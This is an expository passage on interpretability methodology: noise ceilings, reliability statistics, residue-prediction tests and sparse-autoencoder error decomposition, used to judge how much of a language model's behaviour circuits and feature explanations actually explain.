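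In a long answer, one swapped token can change everything after it. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16, 5.74 in float16 and zero in 32-bit. On some other benchmarks, a few tenths of a point of variation remained even in 32-bit. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching between the two 16-bit formats can also change the output, even with the same model, prompt and hardware.

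The remedy is to run the model and the explanation with the same hardware, number format and batch size, or to use deterministic software, which makes the batch size irrelevant. The second option is slower. A job that took Thinking Machines Lab 26 seconds with the usual software took 42 seconds with the faster of its two deterministic versions. That slowdown is modest for research, and the deterministic software restores the ceiling to 100%.

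### Retrained copies

Training usually begins from random weights, so two networks with the same design and training data end up with different weights and different outputs. Whether this lowers the ceiling depends on what the explanation is supposed to cover.

Suppose a researcher measures the logit difference on many prompts in each of several copies of a network. Within each copy, three quarters of the variance across prompts follows a pattern common to all the copies, and the rest is peculiar to that copy. An explanation that makes the same predictions for every copy can capture at most 75% of the variance, so that is the ceiling for a claim about all of them. The ceiling for a claim about one copy is still 100%, because its peculiarities are fixed in its weights and recur on every run.

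If the ceiling for the whole family is 75%, an explanation that captures 72% of the variance has reached 96% of what is possible for the family, but only 72% of what is possible for one copy. A researcher who claims to explain a single set of weights can't use the family's ceiling to excuse the variance the explanation leaves unexplained. The indirect-object circuit is a list of 26 heads in one published set of weights, so its ceiling is 100%.

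Differences between copies are easier to measure than differences between brains, because a copy's outputs contain no noise to remove. In the example, the correlation between any two copies across prompts would be 0.75. Feather and colleagues, who use the agreement between brains as a ceiling, suggest a higher standard for models of the brain that claim to explain variability, which is that differences among copies of the model should resemble differences among real animals. An explanation of a family of networks could aim for a similar standard. If it predicted each copy's peculiarities from its starting weights, for example, the 75% ceiling would no longer apply.

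How much real copies differ depends on their size and on the text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared copies of Pythia, a public family of language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They measured the average KL divergence between the copies' next-token predictions. Early in training, when the models had learned little more than how common each word is, the copies became more alike. They then moved apart as they began to use context. Copies of the larger models slowly converged again, while copies of the smallest finished training about as far apart as they had started. Copies disagreed more about rare words than common ones, and more about nouns, verbs and adjectives than about words like "the". These results show that a ceiling measured on one kind of text, or one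 size of model, may not hold for another. They can't be converted into a percentage like 75%, because KL divergence is not a share of variance.

The ceiling also depends on which copies are included in the family. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared 410-million-parameter copies and found two that were much further from the others than the rest were from one another. Both had sudden jumps in loss during training, and the study left them out of its average. Including them would lower the ceiling, so any claim about "all copies" should make clear whether failed training runs are included.

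Internal components can vary even when behavior is stable. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), copies of Pythia-14M learned to tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words at a similar pace, but the attention heads that mattered most were in different layers. An explanation that named a particular layer would fail for many copies, although one that described only the course of learning could hold for all of them.

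Bali, Stanley and colleagues studied this on a larger scale in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026). They trained up to 50 copies of each of 26 small GPT-style model designs. They matched each attention head in one copy to the head in the same layer of another copy that attended to the most similar positions on 100 prompts. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of these matches fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. The residual stream varied much less between copies.

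The 0.70 is a cosine similarity, not a ceiling, and it probably overstates how similar the heads are. Attention strengths are never negative, so even unrelated heads tend to score above zero, and choosing the best match in each layer raises the figure further. A proper ceiling for claims about mechanism would require a way to decide when two networks work the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call this problem interpretive equivalence and note that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation.

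### The model's own mistakes

A deterministic model makes the same error every time it runs on the same input. GPT-2 small, for example, wrongly prefers "Courtney" to "Sara" on every run of the prompt that Zhang and colleagues examined. Neuroscientists count a neuron's response as signal if it recurs whenever the stimulus does. By that test the model's error is signal rather than noise, so an explanation has to reproduce it, even though it looks like a failure of the mechanism that usually produces the right answer.

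Méloux and colleagues score circuits accordingly, by how often the circuit's answer differs from the model's, even where the model is wrong.

Scoring an explanation against correct answers, rather than the model's own answers, can make it appear to have a ceiling. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that GPT-2 small got 79.7% of their 300 prompts right. An exact copy of the model would also score 79.7% against the correct answers, but it would agree with the model 100% of the time. The missing 20.3 points come from the model's mistakes and don't limit how well someone can explain the model.

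Errors can count as variation only if they differ between copies of a model and the explanation is about the whole family of copies. Suppose someone trains ten copies of GPT-2 small. All ten fail on sentences about keys, and on another prompt, seven prefer "Sara" and three prefer "Courtney". An explanation of the family has to account for the failures on keys, because every copy has them. On the other prompt, no single answer can match more than seven copies, so the three mismatches are variation that a general explanation cannot avoid. An explanation of one of those three copies, however, has to account for its preference for "Courtney".

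Moghadasi and Ghaderi varied the prompts but used a single set of weights, so their results don't show whether retrained copies would also fail on keys.

### A margin of error does not lower the ceiling

A ceiling is the best score any explanation could get. A margin of error is how far a measured score may be from the score on all relevant prompts. Testing on fewer prompts widens the margin of error but doesn't change the ceiling, because an explanation that reproduces the model's output on every prompt will score 100% on a sample of any size.

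A circuit's score changes from sample to sample only because the circuit fits some prompts better than others. Wide variation in the score indicates that the circuit leaves more of the model's behavior unexplained on some prompts than on others, but it doesn't justify leaving that behavior unexplained.

Asiaee calculated margins for circuits of 3 to 13 heads on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The test ran the model on an altered prompt, restored the circuit's normal signals, and measured how much of the normal logit difference came back. Any result above 100% counted as 100%, and any below zero counted as zero. The circuits' averages ranged from 0.959 to 0.972. (These are not comparable with the 87%, which comes from a different test.)

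With 2,000 samples and 95% confidence, the margin was about ±0.070 by one method and ±0.005 by another. The first method, based on Hoeffding's inequality, uses only the number of samples and the range of possible scores, so it allows for the worst case. The second takes into account how much the scores actually vary. Both remain valid if a researcher keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they look convincing. That protection is expensive for the first method. If the researcher had committed to 2,000 samples in advance, its margin would have been

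$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 2000}} = 0.030$$

The best possible score is 1, whatever the margin. With a margin of ±0.070, the circuits can't be told apart, and any of them could have a perfect average. At ±0.005, the best circuit's average is at most about 0.977, so it leaves something out.

Margins help determine whether a drop in faithfulness is real. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found circuits on one version of a task and tested them on 200 prompts from another version, such as sentences with three people instead of two. They used a bootstrap to estimate how much a score might vary by chance, repeatedly resampling the test prompts with replacement and recalculating the score. They used this variation as the margin and counted only larger drops. In GPT-2 small, they compared seven pairs of versions of the indirect-object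 task, and in every pair at least one of the two circuits did worse on the other version by more than this margin.

### Reliability theory applied to circuits

A 2026 proposal would treat a circuit's score like a person's score on a psychological test. It comes from Mechanistic Validity, a website that sets out standards for circuit research. In classical test theory, an observed score $X$ is the sum of a true score $T$ and an error $E$. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

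$$X = T + E \qquad\qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

*Measurement Validity*, Mechanistic Validity's formal version of the proposal, accepts a score if its reliability is at least 0.7 or its 95% confidence interval is no wider than 0.10. If the reliability is too low, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates how many more prompts are needed. For example, doubling a set of 50 prompts would raise a reliability of 0.6 to 0.75.

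Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* applies these standards to the indirect-object circuit and rightly objects that the 87% came without a confidence interval. The website also works through a hypothetical example, introduced with the word "Suppose", in which 200 bootstrap samples of 100 prompts give a standard deviation of 0.06, which puts the circuit's faithfulness between 75% and 99%. With 400 prompts, the interval would narrow to between 81% and 93%. The margin of ±0.15 that the formal version mentions for a score based on 50 prompts is also hypothetical. Neither the example nor this margin is evidence about how uncertain the 87% is.

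Much of the website's practical advice is sound. It recommends reporting confidence intervals and testing a circuit on different prompts from those used to find it. It also recommends working out how much of the error comes from the choice of prompts and how much from the training seed, because adding prompts won't remove differences between models trained with different seeds.

The reliability coefficient is poorly suited to a single circuit. In a psychological test, $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance in true scores among the people who take it. One circuit has only one true score, so it has no such variance. A researcher could calculate the coefficient for a collection of circuits, but the result would depend on which circuits were included. Suppose the standard deviation of the error is 0.06. If the circuits' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, the reliability is 0.92, which passes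 easily, but if they have a standard deviation of 0.03, the reliability is 0.20, which fails badly. Yet each circuit's score is equally precise in both collections. For one circuit, the margin of error is a more direct measure of that precision.

The 0.7 threshold also needs a better justification. *Measurement Validity* describes a reliability below 0.7 as more noise than signal, but by the paper's own formula that is true only below 0.5.

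The case study correctly describes reliability as setting "a ceiling on correlations", because random error weakens the correlation between two sets of scores. If two methods for scoring circuits have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, their scores across many circuits can be expected to correlate at no more than √(0.6 × 0.8), or 0.69, even if both methods measure exactly the same thing. This limits how closely the two methods can agree, not how faithful a circuit can be. It would therefore be a mistake to divide the 87% by a reliability in the way that neuroscientists divide a model's score by its noise ceiling. A network's logits, unlike neural responses, contain no noise, so the error in a circuit's score comes from the choice of prompts.

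## Tests for structure in what is left over

Apart from effects of how the circuit was tested, the behavior a circuit leaves unexplained may follow a rule that the explanation omits, or it may be detail that follows no short rule. Five tests help distinguish these two cases. Most come from fields with noisy data, such as economics and psychology, and need some adjustment before they work on a network.

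### Comparing the explanation with a flexible predictor

People answer the same question differently, so a theory of human choice can make large errors and still be almost as good as any theory could be. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, deal with this by comparing a theory's error with the best achievable error:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

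The baseline is a simple guess, and the best achievable error is what remains after the best possible prediction from the same inputs.

One of their examples uses 8,906 answers from 179 students, who said what certain payment they would accept in place of each of 50 gambles. Guessing the gamble's average payoff gives a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people misjudge probabilities and may value losses differently from gains, has an error of 67.38. To estimate the best achievable error, Fudenberg and colleagues used a lookup table that predicts the average answer other people gave to the same gamble. Its error is 65.58, so the theory's completeness is

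$$\frac{103.81 - 67.38}{103.81 - 65.58} = 95\%$$

The theory removes only 35% of the baseline's error, but no theory could remove much more without knowing something about the person answering. The older expected utility theory, with an error of 99.67, is 11% complete.

A theory with a high score misses little of what its inputs can predict, while a low score means that a better theory could predict more from the same inputs. Both conclusions hold only for the data tested, which here included no gambles with more than two outcomes. A high score can also come from a theory's flexibility. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) took the theories' parameters from earlier research instead of fitting them to the gambles. Prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted, expected utility 85%, and disappointment aversion only 3%. A circuit search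 that keeps whichever connections raise the score may also owe a high score to flexibility.

A lookup table needs many answers to each question. When there are too few, researchers can instead train a flexible machine-learning model and treat its error as the lowest achievable, as *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes. If the model predicts poorly, the theory will look more complete than it is. For example, prospect theory would appear 108% complete if a predictor with an error of 70 replaced the lookup table.

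### Flexible predictors in psychology

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used a flexible predictor to find out what a theory was missing. Their data were about 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom a driverless car should kill. Let $f$ be the true probability of a choice, $g$ the theory's prediction and $y$ the observed data. The average squared error is then

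$$\mathbb{E}\,(y-g)^2 = \mathbb{E}\,(f-g)^2 + \sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise. A theory's largest errors may therefore be mostly noise. Agrawal and colleagues trained a neural network on the decisions and looked for the cases in which the theory disagreed most with the network.

The theory's largest error against the raw data came from a dilemma in which a car was heading toward four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. Of the 649 people who saw it, 99.4% chose to let the humans die, whereas the theory predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of people made that choice, so the data on this one were probably faulty. The largest disagreements between the theory and the network were more useful. They involved people crossing illegally and animals crossing legally, and showed that the theory lacked a general preference for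 saving humans over animals.

After four rounds of such additions, the theory's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's. New experiments confirmed several of the patterns found in the process, including that when people choose between saving a human and a dog, they are less willing to save the human if that person is a criminal. A lookup table scored 80.4%, but it was tested on the same decisions used to build it, which inflates its score.

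The match at 76.8% shows that the theory predicted as well as this network, but a better predictor might still find more structure. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained language models of many sizes on 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. On new participants in familiar experiments, the eight models they compared most closely had average losses between 0.509 and 0.537, as though they had all reached a ceiling. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, the losses ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and larger models did better. Oh and Gobet therefore trust such models as estimates of the noise ceiling only for the kinds of experiment they were trained on. Even there, they note, the training method may be unable to extract some of the structure, in which case all the models would level off at a similar loss without reaching the true noise ceiling.

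The estimation method can matter as much as the data. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimated the upper limit on how well people's labels for the emotions in a text can be predicted. For the same prediction error, its measure of how close a classifier comes to that limit varied from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the estimator.

### When the best predictor is the network itself

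For a network's logits, the best achievable error is zero, because a copy of the network predicts them perfectly. The completeness formula then reduces to

$$1 - \frac{E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{baseline}}}$$

which is an ordinary faithfulness score. To learn anything more, a researcher has to limit the predictor's size or the information it receives.

Suppose we want to predict GPT-2 small's logit difference on each prompt of the indirect-object task. The errors below are invented.

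| Predictor | Mean squared error | Completeness of the circuit against it |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the average | 4.0 | (baseline) |
| Small learner given only the template and the object | 1.6 | 125% |
| The circuit | 1.0 | 100% |
| Small learner given the whole prompt | 0.4 | 83% |
| GPT-2 small itself | 0 | 75% |

The circuit has a lower error than the learner given only the template and the object, so it captures something those two facts do not determine. The learner given the whole prompt has an error 0.6 lower than the circuit's, so at least that much of the circuit's error follows a pattern simple enough for a small learner to find. The remaining 0.4 could be irregular detail or a rule this learner can't learn. The comparison doesn't show how the network produces the pattern, some of which may come from the ablation used to run the circuit.

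*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) evaluates probes, which are small models trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal signals, by comparing each probe's score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score that a declared set of simple inputs allows. The ceiling is the score that the full input allows, which is exactly 1 when the input determines the answer.

In one case, the network had learned to play the board game Othello, and a linear probe could tell whether each square was black, white or empty with 74% accuracy. That score alone doesn't show that the network tracks the board, because a predictor that used only who had placed each disc, and ignored every later flip, reached 80%. When the probe instead classified discs as the player's or the opponent's, it reached 99%, against a baseline of 81%, so the network's signals did reflect the flips. The choice of simple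 inputs for the baseline can determine the conclusion, so Garg recommends stating that choice before looking at the scores, or reporting a series of increasingly rich baselines when no single one is obvious.

### Predicting the residue

A more direct approach is to train a learner on the residue itself:

1. On each prompt, subtract the explanation's output from the model's.
2. Divide the prompts at random into two sets.
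3. On one set, train a flexible learner to predict the difference from features of the prompt.
4. On the other set, measure how well its predictions match the actual differences.

One way to test for structure in the residue, the part of a model's behavior that the explanation leaves out, is to train a second model to predict it from a set of features and then test that second model on new prompts. If the second model explains 30% of the variance on the new prompts, at least 30% of the variance in the residue follows a pattern in those features. If it explains none, there may be no pattern, or the second model may have had the wrong features, too few prompts or too little capacity.

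A simple feature of the prompt can predict where an explanation fails. One rough explanation of GPT-2 small's behavior is that the model always names the recipient. On Moghadasi and Ghaderi's 300 prompts, this explanation fails more often when the prompt mentions keys, and that feature alone accounts for 58% of the variance in its failures. The pattern recurred in other random versions of the prompt set, so it is not a coincidence.

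Janková, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Goodness-of-fit testing in high-dimensional generalized linear models*, turned residue prediction into a formal test for a common family of statistical models. They train a learner, such as a random forest, to predict the errors in one half of the data. They then remove from its predictions nearly everything the original model could have expressed with its own variables, because small mistakes in the fitted weights would otherwise look like missing structure. They use what remains to weight the errors in the other half, and add up the weighted errors. If the original model is correct, the total approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value above 1.64 would occur about 5% of the time.

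The choice of learner barely affects the false-alarm rate, but a poor learner misses more of the structure that is there. *Machine-Learning-Powered Specification Testing in Linear Instrumental Variable Models* (2025) describes a related test for economic models and warns that it cannot detect some kinds of error.

These formal tests assume noisy outcomes. With a network, only the choice of prompts is random, so a learner with the full prompt and unlimited capacity could always predict the residue. The result is informative only because the learner's input or capacity is limited.

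A predictable pattern in the unexplained behavior may come from the test itself rather than from a mechanism the explanation missed. For example, the greater-than circuit's largest errors depended partly on which replacement year the ablation used. A researcher can check for this by training one predictor of the errors on features of the original prompt and another on features of the replacement prompt. If only the second works, the test probably created the pattern.

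### Comparing the misfit with variation between repeats

Classical regression has a test for data with repeated measurements. The spread among answers to the same question can't be the theory's fault, so the test compares it with the rest of the theory's error. With $n$ observations of $m$ distinct inputs, and a theory with $p$ fitted parameters, the statistic is

$$F = \frac{(SS_{\text{theory}} - SS_{\text{repeats}})/(m-p)}{SS_{\text{repeats}}/(n-m)}$$

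where $SS_{\text{theory}}$ is the theory's total squared error and $SS_{\text{repeats}}$ is the total squared distance of each answer from the average for its input. A value near 1 means that variation between repeats can account for the misfit. A much larger value means that the theory gets some of the averages wrong.

The study of gambles has the necessary repeats, because every student judged the same 50 gambles and the lookup table's error is the spread among their answers to each gamble. The published errors give an $F$ of roughly 5 for prospect theory, which has four parameters, and roughly 94 for expected utility, which has one. These values are approximate because the errors come from cross-validation and answers from the same student are not independent. Prospect theory appears to fail the test although it is 95% complete. With thousands of answers, the test can detect missing structure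 even when very little is missing.

If a network's arithmetic is fixed, $SS_{\text{repeats}}$ is zero. Any imperfect explanation therefore has an infinite $F$ and fails the test, even if it is off by only 0.001 on a single prompt. The test is useful when the explanation is meant to cover a family of retrained networks. Each retrained copy then counts as a repeat, and an $F$ near 1 suggests that the explanation has captured most of what the copies have in common.

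Prompts that the explanation treats as equivalent, such as the same sentence with different names, can also serve as repeats. A large $F$ then shows that the residue differs systematically between groups of prompts. A small $F$ is harder to interpret because differences within a group are not noise in a deterministic network, and a rule about the names themselves would be hidden in those differences.

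### Replacing the residue with random values

Noise substitution tests whether the details of the residue affect the network's behavior. It applies to explanations of an internal signal. Researchers have used it on the errors of sparse autoencoders, which rewrite such signals as combinations of simpler features.

1. Divide the signal into the part the explanation accounts for and the remainder.
2. Keep the first part, and replace the remainder with random values of the same overall size.
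3. Let the rest of the network run, and compare its output with the intact model's.

If the output barely changes, the target behavior does not depend on the details of the remainder, and the explanation can leave them out. The remainder may still have structure that matters for some other behavior.

If replacing the remainder with random values changes the output a lot, the remainder may carry information that the network uses, but the random values may also have disrupted the network themselves. The residual stream in GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions at each position, so a random vector of length 10 has a typical size of about 10/√768, or 0.36, along any one direction. The real remainder might have a size of 8 along a direction that a later head reads, in which case the substitution nearly deletes that signal. Or the real remainder might be close to zero along directions that later parts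 of the network are sensitive to, in which case the random vector adds noise there.

Inserting the remainder from another prompt avoids most of this problem because that remainder has a realistic size and direction but no connection to the current prompt. If the behavior survives this swap but not the random vector, the random vector's unusual values probably caused the damage. If the behavior survives neither, the original remainder probably carries information about the prompt. Causal scrubbing relies on similar swaps.

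### Intervening outside the circuit

If a circuit is the whole explanation, changing components outside it should not affect the target behavior. The usual faithfulness test changes all of these components at once. Changing them in small groups, with the circuit intact, can show which groups influence the behavior. The new values should be ones the components normally take, since extreme values may disrupt the circuit even if the components play no part in the behavior.

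*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, by Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, includes a statistical version of this test among three strict requirements for a circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts. The test allows the share to be between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence:** after the circuit is disabled, the performance of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
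- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection added at random.

Shi and colleagues applied these tests to six circuits. Two came from small networks compiled from known programs, so they are correct by construction. The other four came from studies of trained networks.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
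| Compiled: fraction of characters that are "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compiled: reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The results for the compiled networks show that a correct circuit can pass the tests. None of the circuits from trained networks is equivalent to its model, and only the induction circuit passes the independence test. Both circuits from GPT-2 small fail every test. About half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's, can be removed without reducing faithfulness.

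The equivalence test is a poor measure of how much a circuit leaves unexplained because it counts only whether the circuit or the full model does better on each prompt. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 5 above it on half the prompts and 5 below it on the other half passes. A failure does show that the circuit's errors are more often in one direction than the other.

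Failing the independence test is more direct evidence that the circuit leaves out part of the mechanism, since it suggests that the rest of the network still carries information relevant to the task. But the two performances could be related because both vary with something else, such as the sentence template. A circuit passes either test when there is too little evidence of a problem, which is more likely with fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a faulty circuit.

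Shi and colleagues also ran two easier tests against random circuits, which show that the published circuits are far from arbitrary. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. Disabling any of the four circuits did more damage than disabling an equally large random set of connections from the rest of the network. However, when the replacement signals came from altered prompts, disabling the greater-than or indirect-object circuit did more damage than disabling the entire model. This did not happen when the replacement signals were zeros, so they warn against judging a circuit by that kind of damage alone.

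### Residue from a hash function

A thought experiment shows the limit of these tests. A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns any text into a fixed number of bits that look random. The same text always gives the same bits, but changing one letter changes about half of them. Suppose a network performs the indirect-object task by the three-step algorithm, which always produces a logit difference of 3.56. The network then hashes the prompt and adds 0.5 to the logit difference if the first bit of the hash is 1, or subtracts 0.5 if it is 0. If a researcher discovers the three steps but not the hash, the residue is either +0.5 or −0.5 on every prompt, and the prompt fully determines which.

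A flexible predictor trained on examples could do no better than predict 3.56, so the explanation would appear complete. Training a model on the residue would reveal no pattern that held on new prompts. Grouping prompts by template or object would leave only scatter within each group. Replacing the hash bit with a coin toss for each prompt would change about half of the individual outputs, but not their average or spread. Running a prompt twice would give the same output, which would show only that the network is deterministic.

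Interventions would do slightly better. Disabling the components that compute the hash would shift the output by 0.5, showing that something outside the circuit affects it. The shifts would still look random until someone worked out what those components were computing.

Cryptographers have made this idea precise. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) review the theory of pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short secret seed into a long string of bits. No efficient (polynomial-time) test can distinguish a secure generator's output from true randomness with more than a negligible advantage. No one has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography relies on them. Finzi and colleagues conclude that whether data are random or structured depends on the observer's computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020)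 makes a similar point with encrypted messages, which contain much information about the sender's plans that an opponent can't use.

In the thought experiment, no seed is secret, so a researcher who happened to try SHA-256 would go from predicting none of the residue to all of it. A short program can compute the hash, so the residue is missing mechanism, although the tests would classify it as noise or irregular detail.

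Trained networks are unlikely to contain cryptographic hashes, but a search can also miss ordinary patterns. In the Moral Machine data, the neural network did worse than the simple theories when it had few decisions to learn from, and did better only with many more. The rules it helped reveal, such as a preference for humans over animals, depend on combinations of at least twenty of the original variables. A researcher with a smaller dataset, or one who checked only combinations of two or three variables, could have concluded that the theory left no pattern unexplained.

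A failed search is evidence only against patterns it could have detected. A researcher can check which patterns it detects by planting some in the residue. For example, they could add 0.2 to the residue whenever a prompt has a particular combination of template and object, then run the same search again. If the search misses the planted pattern, its failure on the real residue is weak evidence that no similar pattern exists.

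Searching widely has the opposite risk, because someone who tries enough learners and features will eventually find a pattern by chance. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes fixing the prediction and the threshold for success before generating the test data. In a trial on small recurrent networks, 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed to meet thresholds set this way.

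## The unexplained part of sparse-feature explanations

Researchers have studied the unexplained parts of explanations most closely in sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal signals. An autoencoder's error is a vector, so an experimenter can split it, compare it with other vectors, or put it back into the network and see what changes. The 13% that the indirect-object circuit misses is part of the model's output, whereas an autoencoder's error is part of an internal signal and counts as unexplained behavior only if the output depends on it.

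### Features, autoencoders and transcoders

At each position in a text, the residual stream of a modern language model is a list of several thousand numbers. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has numbers and spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite the whole list, $x$, as a sum of features:

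$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + e$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $d_i$ and a strength $f_i(x)$, which is zero for nearly all features on any token. The term $b$ is the same for every input, and $e$ is the error. Training makes the error small while penalizing the autoencoder for using many features at once. A typical autoencoder in this research has about 16,000 features and uses about 60 per token. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

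A transcoder is structured like a sparse autoencoder, which describes what a signal contains, but it takes a layer's input and predicts the layer's output. Its features therefore stand in for the layer's computation and also imply an account of how the network produces that output. This account can be wrong even when the prediction is right.

### A floor under the error

An autoencoder with more features makes smaller errors, but the improvement may have a limit. Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that a power law plus a constant best described how the squared error falls with the number of features, $n$:

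$$\text{error}(n) = c + A\,n^{-\gamma}$$

The second term shrinks toward zero as the autoencoder grows, but $c$ does not. Gao and colleagues speculated that part of the signal is dense, or spread over too many directions for a small set of features to represent. Gaussian noise would also be dense in this sense, but the dense part of a network's signal would be the same on every run.

A common test replaces the signal in the model with its reconstruction (everything except $e$) and reports the percentage of loss recovered, where 0% is the loss with the signal set to zero and 100% is the intact model's loss. As in causal scrubbing, such a poor reference point makes large errors look small. Suppose the loss is 2 for the intact model, 3 with the reconstruction and 13 with zeros. The reconstruction recovers (13 − 3)/(13 − 2), or 91%, even though a rise from 2 to 3 would severely degrade a good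 language model.

Gao and colleagues therefore converted the lost performance into training compute. When they inserted an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4, the loss rose to the level expected of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. This measure is much stricter because a small rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, for example, a model with 10% of the compute has a loss only 12% higher. On the same assumption, the rise from 2 to 3 in the invented example corresponds to training with 1/3,300 of the compute. The conversion doesn't show which abilities suffer, though. An autoencoder might drop a few kinds of information entirely, whereas training with less compute makes a model worse at most things.

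### Splitting the error in two

To find out what the errors consist of, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined 329 autoencoders for Gemma 2, an open model family from Google, and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 signals from ordinary text, found the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the original signal on 150,000 of them, and tested it on the rest. This divides the error into a linear part and a nonlinear part:

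$$e = Bx + n$$

The split is informative because a matrix can capture only simple patterns. If the autoencoder has no feature for French text, for example, its error contains the signal's component along the "French" direction, and a matrix can extract that. Mistakes in how strongly it activates the features it does have depend on thresholds and on which other features are active, so a matrix should predict them poorly.

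The matrix predicted about half of the variance in the error vector, ranging from 15% to 72% across autoencoders. The error's size was easier to predict. A weighted sum of the numbers in the signal predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, and Engels and colleagues put the overall figure at over 90%.

Missing features would explain why the size of the error is so predictable. Suppose an autoencoder lacks two features with perpendicular directions $d_A$ and $d_B$, which have strengths of 3 and 4 when active. The squared length of the error is 9 if only A is active, 16 if only B is, and 25 if both are. The dot product of the signal with $3d_A + 4d_B$ equals the squared length in each case. The prediction is only approximate for real features, which overlap and vary in strength.

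Shrinkage alone does not seem to explain why a matrix can predict the error. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% too short, and a matrix could restore the missing length. But if it did only that, the predicted error would point in almost the same direction as the signal, with a cosine similarity near 1. The actual value was around 0.5.

Larger autoencoders had high error in the same contexts as smaller ones. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, multiplying a small autoencoder's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger one's well. In middle layers, with the number of active features per token held fixed, adding more features shrank the linear part of the error but left the nonlinear part roughly constant, even on individual tokens. In some other layers, the nonlinear part also fell somewhat.

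Engels and colleagues tested how each part of the error affects the model by inserting the reconstruction plus that part and measuring how much of the added loss disappeared. Each part recovered about as much as its size would predict, though the linear part may have done slightly better. Omitting the nonlinear part therefore increases the model's loss, even if that part contains no features that a larger autoencoder could learn.

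### Missing features or error from the method

Engels and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder's error has three sources:

- **Absent features** are features of the network that the autoencoder hasn't learned.
- **Dense content** is the part of the signal that no small set of features can represent.
- **Introduced error** comes from the autoencoder itself, for example when it gives a feature a strength of 3 instead of 4.

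They hypothesize that the linear part is mostly absent features and dense content, and that the nonlinear part is mostly introduced error. To check this on artificial signals with known components, they ran an autoencoder's own reconstructions, which are sums of known features, through the autoencoder again. They hid some features to simulate absent ones, added random noise before the autoencoder to simulate dense content, and added noise after it to simulate introduced error. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the true amount of dense content and 0.90 with the true amount of introduced error.

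Other evidence supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. New autoencoders trained on each part left 54% of the variance unexplained in the linear part and 59% in the nonlinear part, and the features from the linear part were about five percentage points more interpretable. These differences are real but small. The artificial test also failed when the signals were sums of random vectors instead of learned features, so its success depends on real signals resembling an autoencoder's own output. Because Engels and colleagues define the nonlinear part by subtraction, it would also contain anything the network represents nonlinearly.

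If the hypothesis is right, adding features would reduce the linear part, which contains information about the network that the explanation has left out. It would do little to reduce the nonlinear part, which is error that the explanation itself introduces. A better way of choosing feature strengths should reduce that error, but when Engels and colleagues tried one, it lowered the total unexplained variance by 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Features from the preceding layer's components did better, predicting between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error.

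### Real errors and random errors

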